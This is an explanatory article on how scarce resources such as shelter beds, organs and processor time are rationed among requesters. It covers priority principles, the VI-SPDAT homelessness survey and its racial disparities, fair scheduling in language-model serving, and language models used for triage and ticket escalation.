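# How language models ration scarce resources among competing requesters

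## What rationing is and where a language model enters it

Rationing means dividing a limited supply among people who together want more than there is. Hospitals ration intensive-care beds and donor organs, cities ration places in homeless shelters, and computing centres ration processor time. Some institutions have a written procedure, and others leave the decisions largely to front-line staff. Language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to take over parts of this work. They can read applications, compare applicants, and in some designs select who receives the resource.

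According to *Rationing Services*, a chapter of Lipsky's 1980 book on public agencies, an agency can ration by changing the total on offer or by dividing a fixed total among recipients. The United States did both with car tyres in the Second World War, restricting production for domestic use and giving doctors priority for the tyres that remained. A language model that sorts shelter applications affects only how the beds are divided, because someone else has already fixed the number of beds.

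*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) defines scarcity in public services as a situation in which N people need a resource, B units are available, each person can receive at most one unit, and B is smaller than N. A requester is a person, team or program asking for a share. A priority rule is a stated procedure that turns facts about requesters into an order of service. "Oldest application first" is a priority rule, but "help the most deserving" becomes one only when somebody says which facts make a requester deserving.

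### The principles behind priority rules

Arrival order is probably the most familiar rationing principle. It takes little information to apply, and a doctor who follows it never has to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to a later arrival. The bioethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) reject it in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. They argue that in practice it favors people who hear about the resource early, travel quickly and can wait without losing wages or arranging child care.

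A lottery gives every requester the same chance and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores every difference between them, including whether a patient would gain 40 years of life or four months. Health systems seldom use lotteries, though Oregon once allocated access to Medicaid, the public health insurance program, by lot. *Lottery or Triage?*, an experiment on public preferences during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites expert advice from that period to avoid first-come, first-served and to draw lots among patients with similar prospects.

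Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, distinguishes need from benefit by imagining that a single number, w, measures how well off a person is. Greatest need means serving whoever has the lowest w before the allocation, as emergency rooms and most American homelessness services try to do. Greatest benefit means serving whoever's w would rise the most. Battlefield medics follow this rule when they pass over soldiers who will recover unaided and soldiers whom nobody can save. Das's third rule, best final outcome, favours whoever would have the highest w afterwards. A selective school follows it by admitting children who were already going to excel, even if the school adds little.

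Equal shares work for goods that can be divided. Three teams can split twelve processor hours into four each, although if every job needs six hours, none will finish. For goods that cannot be divided, such as kidneys, Persad and colleagues take equal treatment to mean equal chances, which a lottery provides.

Rationing by payment gives priority to whoever contributes most to the cost. Persad and colleagues do not consider it plausible for scarce life-saving treatment. Rationing by past contribution favours requesters for what they have already done, such as donating an organ. They accept it in narrow cases, where someone irreplaceable has made a serious sacrifice, but judgments of social worth have a bad history. In the 1960s a Seattle committee rationed dialysis machines partly by such judgments and favoured parents and churchgoers. One critic objected that the Pacific Northwest was "no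 place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure."

People disagree about which of these principles is fairest. For *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland, including general practitioners and people with no medical background. For donor organs, 83.8% of lay respondents rated "sickest first" as fair and 69.5% rated the waiting list as fair. Persad and colleagues exclude both principles. General practitioners rated the patient's prognosis highest, with 79.7% calling it fair. Both groups rated payment, past contribution and lotteries as very unfair.

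### One bed and three requesters

Suppose a shelter has one free bed and three people have asked for it. The shelter has a good estimate of each person's risk of serious harm, with and without the bed.

| Requester | Arrived | Risk without the bed | Risk with the bed | Drop in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| B | second | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| C | third | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

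The bed goes to A under arrival order. It goes to B under greatest need, because B faces the worst night without it. It goes to C under greatest benefit, because the bed would lower C's risk by 40 points, compared with 10 for each of the others. A lottery gives each of them a one in three chance.

Better information about A, B and C can change whom a given principle selects, but it doesn't settle which principle to use. Suppose the shelter learns by phone that C's sister has a spare room, so that C's risk without the bed is really 15%. The bed would then benefit C by only 5 points, and greatest benefit would no longer select C, leaving A and B tied. But a manager who favoured need before the call has no reason to switch to benefit after it.

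A defender of benefit can reply that giving the bed to C is expected to leave the fewest people harmed. With no bed at all, the expected number is 1.6 (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5). Giving the bed to C lowers it to 1.2, while giving it to A or B lowers it only to 1.5. This settles the matter only if the number of people harmed is all that counts, which the defender of need denies. A rule's long-term effects can also carry some weight. Das points out that transplant systems commonly put sicker patients first, even where total outcomes might be better otherwise, because passing them over would leave people feeling that society could abandon them. Someone still has to decide how much benefit to give up to prevent that feeling. Persad and colleagues make the same point about medicine when they write that there are "no value-free medical criteria for allocation."

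Most real systems therefore mix principles. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan applied need, maximising and egalitarian principles to a hypothetical choice among four patients. They report that members of the public who discussed the case in small groups seemed to want a combination of all three. A common way to combine principles is a points score, which is totalled from answers to fixed questions and used to rank requesters. The people who design the score make the value judgment when they set the weights, such as how many points to give for a year of waiting or for a worse prognosis.

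Someone must also decide how strictly to follow the priority order. Moon and Guha compare serving the top category until the supply runs out with giving each category a fixed share. If there are ten beds for ten people in high need and thirty in lower need, strict ranking gives every bed to the high-need group. Reserving six beds for the high-need group and four for the rest gives each person in high need a 60% chance of a bed and each person in lower need about a 13% chance.

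### Institutions and front-line staff

When the facts don't determine which principle to use, the institution that holds the resource usually chooses one. The social theorist Jon Elster called this "local justice", which *Justice and the allocation of scarce resources* (1993) defines as the allocation by institutions of scarce goods and necessary burdens. In *Local Justice* (1992), Elster studied how universities admit students, how armies choose conscripts and how firms decide whom to lay off. He mainly aimed to explain these practices, and he found that different settings rely on different principles, so a rule that seems obvious in a transplant ward may look strange in an admissions office.

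Local rules also change people's behaviour. Roth (1993), in a review of Elster's *Local Justice*, gives the example of American transplant lists, where time on the list earned priority. Doctors began listing fetuses with heart defects so that they would accumulate waiting time before birth. The listing rules had to change because they had started to produce allocations that their designers never intended.

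Individual workers within institutions also make rationing decisions. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning room to depart from a rule or interpret it in a particular case. Typical examples are teachers, police officers, judges and social workers. Legislators and managers set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but the worker decides whether a particular family qualifies. Lipsky argues that these decisions, added together, effectively become the policy. He also thought that society was unwilling to let machines make decisions about people.

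That last judgment can now be tested. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Street-Level AI* that the most likely near-term use of AI in this area is to assist or replace street-level bureaucrats, and that researchers should study it there rather than in abstract moral puzzles. A model's odd habit of judgment affects every office that uses it, rather than a single caseworker's caseload, which is a difference of scale that Lipsky had no reason to consider.

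### Three jobs a model can do

A language model can take over part of the caseworker's job by extracting the facts that a rule needs, comparing or scoring requesters, or making the allocation itself.

In customer support, a language model may make judgments as well as extract information. *TickIt* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads customers' tickets for cloud services and identifies the product each one concerns, because similar complaints can differ in severity from product to product. The model also helps determine whether a ticket needs escalation, a step that could otherwise be left to a fixed rule. How individual customers expressed themselves affected the model's performance.

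Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models in separate queries for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. The probability is an estimate of fact that a rule could use. The recommendation also reflects a judgment about how bad it is to miss an emergency compared with sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, so two doctors can agree on the probability and still disagree on what to do.

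Pokharel and colleagues had language models compare the records of two households and choose which one should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term program, and which should get emergency shelter. In a second task, which used questionnaires from St. Louis, the researchers combined many such comparisons into a full ranking. This method is both attractive and worrying because nobody has to write down what makes one household more vulnerable than another.

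*TRIAGE* (2026) had models allocate computing time outright by dividing a limited budget of tokens, the small units of text they process and produce, among competing problems. No model configuration did best on all four sets of problems, and performance fell sharply when the planned allocations were enforced. The requesters here are tasks, so the experimenters could score the result by whether each problem was solved, whereas a shelter has no comparable way to score its decisions.

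Extraction carries risk even though humans control the rule, because the rule can use only the information the model passes on. If the model wrongly summarises B's situation as "moderate risk", even a perfectly fair rule will put B in the wrong place.

### How researchers test for priorities

Much of the evidence on models comes from forced choices, tests that make the model pick one requester with no option to refuse, draw lots or ask for more information. In the housing test by Pokharel and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 at first responded that it was unqualified to choose, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it chose. Forced choices show clearly which requesters a model favors, but they don't show whether it would have taken one of the other options, which a shelter would want to know. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a version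 of its test, with one kidney and two patients, that adds an option such as a coin flip.

Researchers test which details affect a model's choices by using paired cases, which are identical except for one detail. An experimenter could submit the three shelter requests twice, changing only B's name. If the bed goes to someone else the second time, the cause is either the name or chance, and repeating both versions many times shows which. Dickerson and colleagues make the comparison within a single choice. In nine of their fourteen scenarios, the two patients differ only in age, only in drinking habits or only in the number of dependents. They ran each model through the full set 60 times.

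When the output is a whole ranking, the usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 1 when two rankings agree fully, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of requesters and d is how many places each one moves between the two rankings. Suppose a model ranks five requesters P, Q, R, S, T on one run and Q, P, R, T, S on the next. Four of them move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the second run had instead produced R, S, P, T, Q, the squares would add up to 22 and ρ would be −0.1, about what shuffled cards would give.

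A high correlation can still hide a change that matters to somebody. In the 0.8 example, if there is only one bed, P gets it on the first run and Q on the second. Some studies, including *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), use Kendall's tau instead. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. The same two rankings have a tau of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, so tau and rho values are not interchangeable.

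### Three views of where the priorities should come from

One view is that people should write a rule and ordinary software should apply it, with the model at most extracting the facts. Another is that the model should have the kind of discretion Lipsky described, reading the whole request and weighing what it finds, including circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw. The third, which Yamin and colleagues defend for emergency care, is that people should state the priorities, such as how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, and the model should apply them case by case.

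The views differ first on whether a rule written in advance can capture enough of what matters about a requester. The case for the model's own judgment also depends on whether its default priority, the one its choices reveal when it has no rule, is defensible and consistent from one run to the next. Stating the priorities helps only if models follow them. Irrelevant details are a danger under all three views, because even a fixed rule depends on whoever reads the application. Each view also leaves open who has the authority to choose between A, B and C.

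## The case for a fixed rule outside the model

A shelter could use a language model without letting it choose between A, B and C. The model would read each application and fill in a form, and a staff member would check the entries. A few lines of ordinary code would then add up the points and sort the list. The priorities would stay in a document that the shelter's managers wrote and can rewrite.

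The main argument for this arrangement is accountability. Anyone can read the rule before the shelter applies it, and the same answers give the same score whoever is on duty. A requester who loses can dispute a particular entry ("I went to hospital four times, not three") and work out how the correction would change their score. If the managers think the rule favours the wrong people, they can alter one weight and rerun last year's cases to see whose ranking would have changed. This is much harder when the judgment happens inside a language model, because there is no written rule to cite or amend.

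Homelessness services and AI computing both use written rules to ration resources on a large scale, so the argument for a fixed rule can be checked against their record.

### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reports that services often went to whoever came first before the United States and Canada set up coordinated systems for housing homeless people. Since 2012 the US housing department has required the communities it funds to use a standard assessment and put the most vulnerable people first. Many adopted the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a free survey that the consultancy OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions launched in 2013. Researchers have since compared language models' rankings with VI-SPDAT scores.

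OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015) sets out the second version for single adults. The interview usually takes less than seven minutes and requires no special training to conduct. The maximum score is 17 points: one for being 60 or older, two for housing history, four for risks, four for daily functioning and six for health.

Suppose a 61-year-old woman sleeps in a park and has been homeless for 14 months. Her age, sleeping place and length of homelessness earn one point each. In the past six months she has been to an emergency room three times and taken one ambulance, and four such contacts earn another point. Heart disease, stopping a prescribed drug and having no planned activities that make her feel fulfilled add three more, for a total of seven.

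The form shows a recommendation beside the total score. A score of 0 to 3 means no housing intervention, and 4 to 7 means an assessment for rapid re-housing, a short-term rent subsidy. A score of 8 or more means an assessment for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind of help. If the woman also said that drinking would make it hard for her to stay housed, her score would rise to 8 and the form would recommend assessing her for permanent supportive housing.

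In Los Angeles, case managers ask homeless people a set of scored questions aloud, and agencies generally give people with higher total scores higher priority for offers of permanent housing (The Markup, *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System*, 2023). A case manager still makes the final match, so some discretion remains.

The scoring discards much of the information it collects. A person with three emergency service contacts gets no points, while a person with four or forty gets one. Somebody with heart disease gets the same physical-health point as someone who also has kidney disease and a disability. Refusing to answer usually counts as a no, so a person who won't tell a stranger about drug use or sex work scores lower than an equally vulnerable person who will.

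Another objection to the weights, raised by Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, is that neither the points nor the cutoffs are based on data about what happens to people after they receive housing, or on how many homes become available. A high score indicates need, but not necessarily that the most intensive housing would benefit that person most. Tang and colleagues propose a different fixed rule, which estimates each person's chance of leaving homelessness with each kind of help, subtracts an amount that reflects how scarce that help is, and puts the person in the queue where the difference is largest. Using Los Angeles data, they estimate that this would raise the rate of exits from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year.

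Evidence on whether the score predicts outcomes is mixed. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) describes one study in which the youth version predicted who would return to homelessness and another, on single adults, that found the opposite. It also notes that some answers may vary with who asks the questions. Answers could likewise vary if a language model filled in the form from case notes.

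The most serious criticism concerns race. The Markup analyzed more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area and found that white people received "high acuity" scores more often than Black people, year after year (Los Angeles Times, 2023). Among people under 25 surveyed in 2021, 67% of white respondents reached the highest-priority group, compared with 56% of Latino respondents. The National Alliance counts at least three other studies that found racial disparities. These figures alone don't show that the groups were equally vulnerable, but the people who administered the survey also had little faith in it. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, 2023) describes a 2020 poll of 45 Los Angeles providers, in which only 13% thought the survey worked "very well" for white clients and 6% for Black clients.

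OrgCode accepts that it never designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind, and says that whenever it tried to include race or gender as a criterion, it was advised that this would break fair housing law. Its main defence is that communities misused the survey, which was labelled "decision assistance" and was supposed to be followed by a full assessment. That is a reasonable complaint about the agencies, but the outcome was fairly predictable, because busy staff with thousands of people waiting will tend to follow a single number with a recommendation beside it.

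### Sharing processors among users of AI services

Companies that run language models have a rationing problem of their own, because at busy times requests exceed what their processors can handle. Ordinary scheduling code decides whose request runs next. The language model only answers the requests and takes no part in ordering them. (Some firms do have a model read messages for urgency, which is a different design.)

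The simplest scheduling rule is arrival order, but it lets one enormous job hold up many small ones behind it. Quotas partly address this by capping what each customer may use in a given period, however long the queue is.

Providers also sell priority. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the options in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*. At the expensive end, a customer can rent processors that nobody else uses or reserve guaranteed capacity. Customers on priority tiers get preferential treatment on shared machines, while standard service varies with the load. The cheapest tiers, usually called flex and batch, offer a discount to customers who accept slower or delayed answers.

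Engineers first developed fair queueing for computer networks. It is designed to give each user an equal share of service. One version for language models, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total of the text it has processed for each client and next serves the waiting client with the lowest total.

Equal shares are harder to define when users need different things. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed an answer. In its standard example, users A and B share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A task of A's therefore takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource, meaning the resource A uses the largest fraction of. A task of B's takes 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

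Under the rule, the scheduler gives the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share. Both shares start at zero, so it can begin with either user.

| Next task goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors | Processors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 6 |
| A | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5 |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4 |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each holds two thirds of the resource it uses most. Algebra gives the same answer. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, equal dominant shares require 4x/18 = 3y/9, and using all the processors requires x + 3y = 9, so x = 3 and y = 2. Splitting both resources equally would leave both users worse off, because each would get 4.5 processors and 9 GB, and A could run only two whole tasks and B only one.

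The calculation treats users' claims as equal, which is a value judgment. The allocation would be the same if A were scheduling ambulances and B were rendering cartoons. An operator who disagreed could give A a larger weight, but would have to write that weight down.

### Schedulers for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results. One task can require hundreds of requests. A scheduler that treats every request fairly may still treat tasks unfairly, because small delays add up.

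Lee and colleagues therefore measure fairness over the whole task. Their starting point is slowdown:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{shared}} + T_{\text{queue}}}{T_{\text{alone}}}$$

An agent's slowdown is the total time its requests spend waiting and running on shared machines, divided by the time they would take with the machine to themselves. A 60-second wait gives a 30-second task a slowdown of 3 and a ten-minute task a slowdown of 1.1, if nothing else delays them. To separate unfairness from a generally busy system, Lee and colleagues compare each agent with what it would have received under an equal split among active jobs. The resulting normalized slowdown is 1 when an agent gets its fair share and higher when it gets less.

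Changes that speed up service for the typical user can make the worst delays longer. Engines save intermediate results for text they have already processed so they don't have to compute them again. When Lee and colleagues kept each agent's saved results in memory while it waited for a tool, the median normalized slowdown fell from 1.4 to 1.0, but the 99th percentile rose from 6.6 to 10.7. The saved results occupied memory that other agents were waiting for.

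Their scheduler, Duru, moves agents up the queue as they fall behind and can admit a badly delayed agent even when the memory budget is full. Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, it cut the 99th-percentile figure by an average of 44.4%, while total output ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the comparison system's. Fairness got worse in one combination because long new prompts were slowing down all the agents already being served, which reordering the queue could not fix.

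Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Justitia* that users care about when their task finishes, not about holding an equal share at every moment. Their scheduler works out the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing, then serves them in that order, letting each use as much of the machine as it needs. In a test with two document-merging agents, the average completion time fell from 210 to 166 seconds, and neither agent finished later than before. In a larger test, the average completion time was 57.5% lower than with the Virtual Token Counter, although 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average. The method depends on predictions of how much work each agent will need, which a small neural network makes from past runs. Duru avoids such predictions by tracking what has already happened.

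### Bidding for a place in the queue

Paid tiers are crude because a provider typically offers only two or three of them. In *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), users instead state how much they would pay to move a request from the back of the queue to the front. Serving the highest bidder first is wasteful because it separates requests that begin with the same text and could share saved results. In the paper's experiments, serving requests strictly in order of bid raised average delay by as much as 12 times.

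The auction keeps requests that share a long opening together and orders these groups by average bid. Suppose three requests share a long opening and have bids of 9, 0 and 0, while an unrelated request has a bid of 4. The group averages 3, so the request with the bid of 4 goes first and the one with the bid of 9 goes second. Each user pays for the loss their bids impose on everyone else, which makes it sensible to bid what earlier service is worth to them.

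When the value of each request was independent of the others, the auction raised total welfare by 12% to 18.6% compared with an ordering that ignored bids, and average delay barely changed. Welfare here is measured by willingness to pay, and a well-funded company can outbid a charity whose request matters more. That may be easier to accept for processor time than for life-saving treatment.

### Priorities hidden in technical defaults

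In computing, often nobody chose the fixed rule as a rule for rationing, although the case for fixed rules assumes that somebody did. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compares two widely used programs for running language models. vLLM 0.6.3 admits waiting requests in arrival order. SGLang 0.4.1 first admits the request with the most text already in storage, because that request takes the least computation to start.

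Under SGLang's default, a company that sends thousands of requests with the same long instructions can go ahead of a person who arrived earlier with a new question. There is a good engineering reason for this, which is speed. When the two programs handled equal amounts of work, SGLang's 95th-percentile wait for the first piece of an answer was 2.4 to 6.4 times shorter than the other program's. Anwar and Keshvadi consider this consistent with SGLang's ordering, though other differences between the programs could contribute. But the default also sets a priority among customers, and an operator who installs SGLang for its speed may never have considered whether repetitive requests should come first.

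Another setting in the same comparison determines whether the machine reads a long new prompt in one go, making people already being served wait, or reads it in pieces and keeps serving them in between. SGLang 0.4.1 turned on reading in pieces for any graphics processor with less than 25 GB of memory. vLLM 0.6.3 turned it on only when the operator allowed prompts and answers longer than 32,768 tokens in total. Anwar and Keshvadi took the settings from what each program reported at start-up, since these can differ from what the operator requested. Under SGLang's rule, a hardware upgrade could change who waits for whom without anyone editing a policy. People can inspect written code, but to check the priority it sets, someone has to know that it sets one.

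### Strict priority and gaps between groups

A deliberately chosen rule can also have unintended effects. In *The Paradox of Prioritization*, Moon and Guha examine how an agency's ranking of people by category affects subgroups, such as refugees or an ethnic minority. They assume no discrimination within a category, so everyone in it has the same chance. A subgroup's overall chance is then the average of the category chances, weighted by how many of its members are in each.

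In the earlier example, ten people are in high need and thirty are in lower need. Suppose they are also split into two groups of twenty, with eight of the high-need people in group X and two in group Y.

| Beds | Rule | Chance for X | Chance for Y | X's chance divided by Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | High need first | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 10 | Six beds for high need, four for the rest | 32% | 18% | 1.8 |
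| 25 | High need first | 70% | 55% | 1.3 |

Under strict priority, the ratio is largest when beds are scarcest, because most of Y's members are in the category that gets no beds. Weighted shares reduce the ratio by giving every category a share of the beds. If Y had no members in high need, strict priority with ten beds would leave all of Y with no chance of getting one.

The gap between two subgroups' chances of receiving help can look small or large depending on the measure. Moon and Guha give an example in which one subgroup has a 40% chance and another has 1%. If a slightly bigger budget adds one percentage point to each, the difference stays at 39 points, but the first subgroup goes from 40 times as likely as the second to receive help to about 20 times as likely. They suggest that officials may look at the difference while people in the queue notice the ratio.

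They then apply the two rules to Toronto shelter data, with families ranked above single adults. The ranking doesn't use refugee status, but refugees are more likely than others to be in families. With housing for only 5% of the shelter population, strict priority gives refugees a 5.5% chance of housing and non-refugees 4.4%. The gap is about one percentage point, but it makes a refugee's chance 26% higher. Splitting the housing 70 to 30 between families and single adults reduces that advantage to 13%.

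Moon and Guha chose the 70 to 30 split arbitrarily and modelled a single round of allocation, so the Toronto figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. In the ten-bed example, weighted shares leave four people in high need without a bed so that four in lower need can have one. Whether that is worth doing depends partly on why X has more members in high need. If X's members really are in more danger, a need-based rule should produce the gap. But the questionnaire may miss dangers that Y's members face, in which case the gap is an error that strict priority magnifies.

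### Correcting a visible flaw

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that people found all these problems because the rules were written down. Agencies in the Los Angeles area used a standard survey and recorded a score each time, so reporters could count who scored high. Caseworkers' private impressions would have left no such record. Moon and Guha could also calculate the effect of a 70 to 30 split before anyone adopted it.

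Some corrections are also quick. Hennepin County (2020), in Minnesota, circulated a study in December 2019 that found the VI-SPDAT survey unfairly favoured white people. Less than three months later, on March 3, 2020, the county's coordinated entry committees voted to stop using it.

Replacing a survey can take a lot of work, as it has in Los Angeles. Between 2020 and 2023, a team that included the USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society cut the survey from 35 questions to 19. The team chose questions based on how well they predicted events such as jail, hospitalization, psychiatric holds and death, and a board made up largely of service providers and people who had been homeless reworded many of them. Case managers and 49 clients responded well in a pilot that tested whether the new questions were acceptable, but it did not test whether the right people got homes. The team also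 warned that "fair prioritization is not the same as fair allocation of resources", because the county still had to decide what each score should entitle someone to. According to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024), local politicians were pressing for reform that year and the housing agency was still taking steps towards it.

People may also keep using a rule after its maker stops supporting it. In December 2020, OrgCode announced that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT. But OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* warned that switching it off too fast might bring the system to a halt, because many local databases and procedures relied on it. Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025) still prepared interviewers in Napa County, California, to use the survey.

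The reply is correct but incomplete, because a correctable rule only helps if somebody looks for its flaws and has the authority to fix them. Of the 57 papers on homelessness algorithms in Moon and Guha's 2024 review, only nine examined fairness or bias. Individual appeals can fail too. The Los Angeles Times described a woman named Jones who scored too low for housing and kept asking her case manager why. "He didn't know," she said, although the scoring rules were public.

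Changing the weights can't account for facts the form leaves out. The VI-SPDAT has no question about whether a relative has a spare room, so the discovery about C's sister would not change C's score. Somebody would have to add a question to the form or let a caseworker depart from it.

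## The case for letting the model judge each request

The argument for letting a language model judge each request starts from the discretion caseworkers have. They can depart from the form and consider what applicants say in their own words, but a caseworker with two hundred files may not read far enough to learn that an applicant's sister has a spare room. A model can read every file to the end, and reread it whenever something changes.

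The model in *TickIt* also looks for the product behind each complaint, because the same words can describe problems of different severity. "Multiple instances have encountered errors" could mean a serious outage of rented graphics processors, or only a few failed retries in offline data-processing jobs. A form could include a box for the product, but each new box fixes one kind of case, and requesters keep bringing new kinds.

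### What caseworkers did before the scoring forms

Discretion is worth copying only if people have used it well. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examined this question using records from St. Louis for 2007 to 2014, when the city's homelessness services had no explicit formula for priority. The records cover households entering the system for the first time and include 34 facts about each, such as income, age and calls to a hotline.

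The researchers first looked for simple rules that would reproduce the caseworkers' choices. They fitted short decision trees, which predict the service a household received from the answers to at most four questions about it. They counted an assignment as discretionary if it differed from the prediction. The trees matched 9,481 of 12,546 assignments, which left 3,065, or about 24%, as discretionary.

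In 688 of those cases, the trees predicted emergency shelter but caseworkers chose transitional housing, the more intensive program. The researchers gave each household a vulnerability score modelled on the VI-SPDAT and estimated how much it stood to gain from the better placement:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{return to homelessness} \mid \text{shelter}) - P(\text{return to homelessness} \mid \text{transitional housing})$$

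The researchers then drew 1,000 random groups of 688 from all the households predicted to receive shelter. The real group was less vulnerable on average than the random groups and had more to gain. Both averages fell outside the random groups' range, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart and gives no figure for how many returns to homelessness the choices prevented.

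Caseworkers moved another 749 households the other way, from predicted transitional housing to shelter. These households were also less vulnerable than average, but they didn't stand to lose an unusual amount. Without seeing any of these estimates, caseworkers seem to have made room for people who would gain a lot without taking places from those who needed them most. In terms of the three-requester example, they sometimes chose C over B, which someone who believes in greatest need would count as a mistake.

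The study gives only limited support to reading free text, because a more complex program using the same 34 recorded facts predicted the caseworkers' choices much better than the short trees did. The chance that the program ranked a household that received a service above one that didn't rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for emergency shelter, and from 0.87 to 0.94 for transitional housing. The caseworkers' consistency is reassuring, but much of their apparent discretion followed patterns in the recorded fields, which a longer fixed rule could copy. The caseworkers also had experience of local services, so their record isn't evidence that a model would judge well.

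### How a model turns text into a queue

The model extracts the facts that affect each request's urgency, such as symptoms, a deadline or the number of people affected. It then either assigns each request a level, for example from 1 to 5, or compares requests two at a time. Ordinary code sorts the requests and usually breaks ties by arrival time. When a new request or message comes in, the model judges it and the code inserts it into the order.

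Assigning each request a level takes little compute because the model processes it once. But many requests tie, and clinicians disagree about what counts as "urgent". Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) therefore used comparisons in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* to sort patients' messages to their doctors. The model receives two messages, sometimes with the patients' health records, and chooses which one the doctor should see first. After comparing every pair, the system sorts messages by the share of comparisons each one wins.

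Comparing every pair of messages in an inbox of n messages takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 435 for 30 messages. Adding a thirty-first message takes only 30 more, because the system can reuse the earlier results.

A model may also favour a message because of its position in the prompt. One method that Gatto and colleagues tested handles this by asking about each pair in both orders. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability that B is more urgent when B comes second, and a 60% probability that A is more urgent when A comes second. Asking once would favour whichever message came second, but comparing the two answers favours B.

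Most of the training labels came from clinicians' replies to patients, which a language model graded for urgency. A message counted as most urgent if the clinician had sent the patient to an emergency department. Small models trained this way scored 15 to 16 points higher at sorting inboxes than untrained models of the same size. The training taught them to copy clinicians' priorities, so part of their judgment comes from the clinicians who wrote the replies.

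### Urgency as a scheduling rule

The schedulers in the previous section ignore the content of a request. Hua, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference*, built one that uses it, with medical emergencies as the test case. It works as follows:

1. A small language model, DistilBERT, assigns each request one of five urgency levels, based on a scale that emergency departments use.
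2. A second predictor estimates how long the answer will be, and so how much processing time it needs.
3. The scheduler keeps waiting requests in a heap, a data structure that always has the top item ready. It sorts them by urgency level and then by estimated time remaining.
4. Before each step of computation, the processor takes the requests at the top. It can interrupt a less urgent request, which goes back into the heap.

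A request at the most urgent level with a minute of work left therefore goes ahead of a less urgent one that needs only one more second.

The researchers simulated bursts of up to 100 simultaneous requests, a tenth of a second apart. The most urgent requests waited up to 0.08 seconds per token of the answer. They waited 1.7 times as long when the highest-priority job ran first, 6.1 times as long when the shortest job ran first, and 8.7 times as long when jobs ran in arrival order. The researchers then replaced the simulated requests with about 1,000 annotated emergency conversations. The most urgent waits were up to 19 times shorter than in arrival order with the same spacing, and up to 167 times shorter when requests came a second apart.

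These gains depend on the labels. Hua and colleagues raised the labeller's error rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured the wait per token:

| Requests | Wait at error rate 0.1 | Wait at error rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent level | 0.02 s | 0.07 s |
| Second level | 0.03 s | 0.22 s |
| All requests | 0.13 s | 0.12 s |

The most urgent requests waited three and a half times as long even though the average wait fell slightly, so an operator who watched only the average would think the worse labeller was better.

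Labelling also takes time. When the labeller needed a thousandth of a second per request, the average wait was 0.04 seconds per token, but when it needed a full second, the average wait was 2.56 seconds per token. DistilBERT is small and fast, but a large model that reasons at length about every request could take more time than the better order saves. And because the sorting rule ignores how long a request has waited, a steady stream of emergencies could delay a routine question indefinitely.

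### Support tickets

Support desks usually have time for a slower reading. *TickIt* runs on ByteDance's cloud platform and analyses a ticket again each time the conversation continues, so a complaint that looked minor at first can move up once the customer explains what has broken. Between August and December 2024, the system processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Staff rated 472 of the escalations and considered about 81% of those appropriate.

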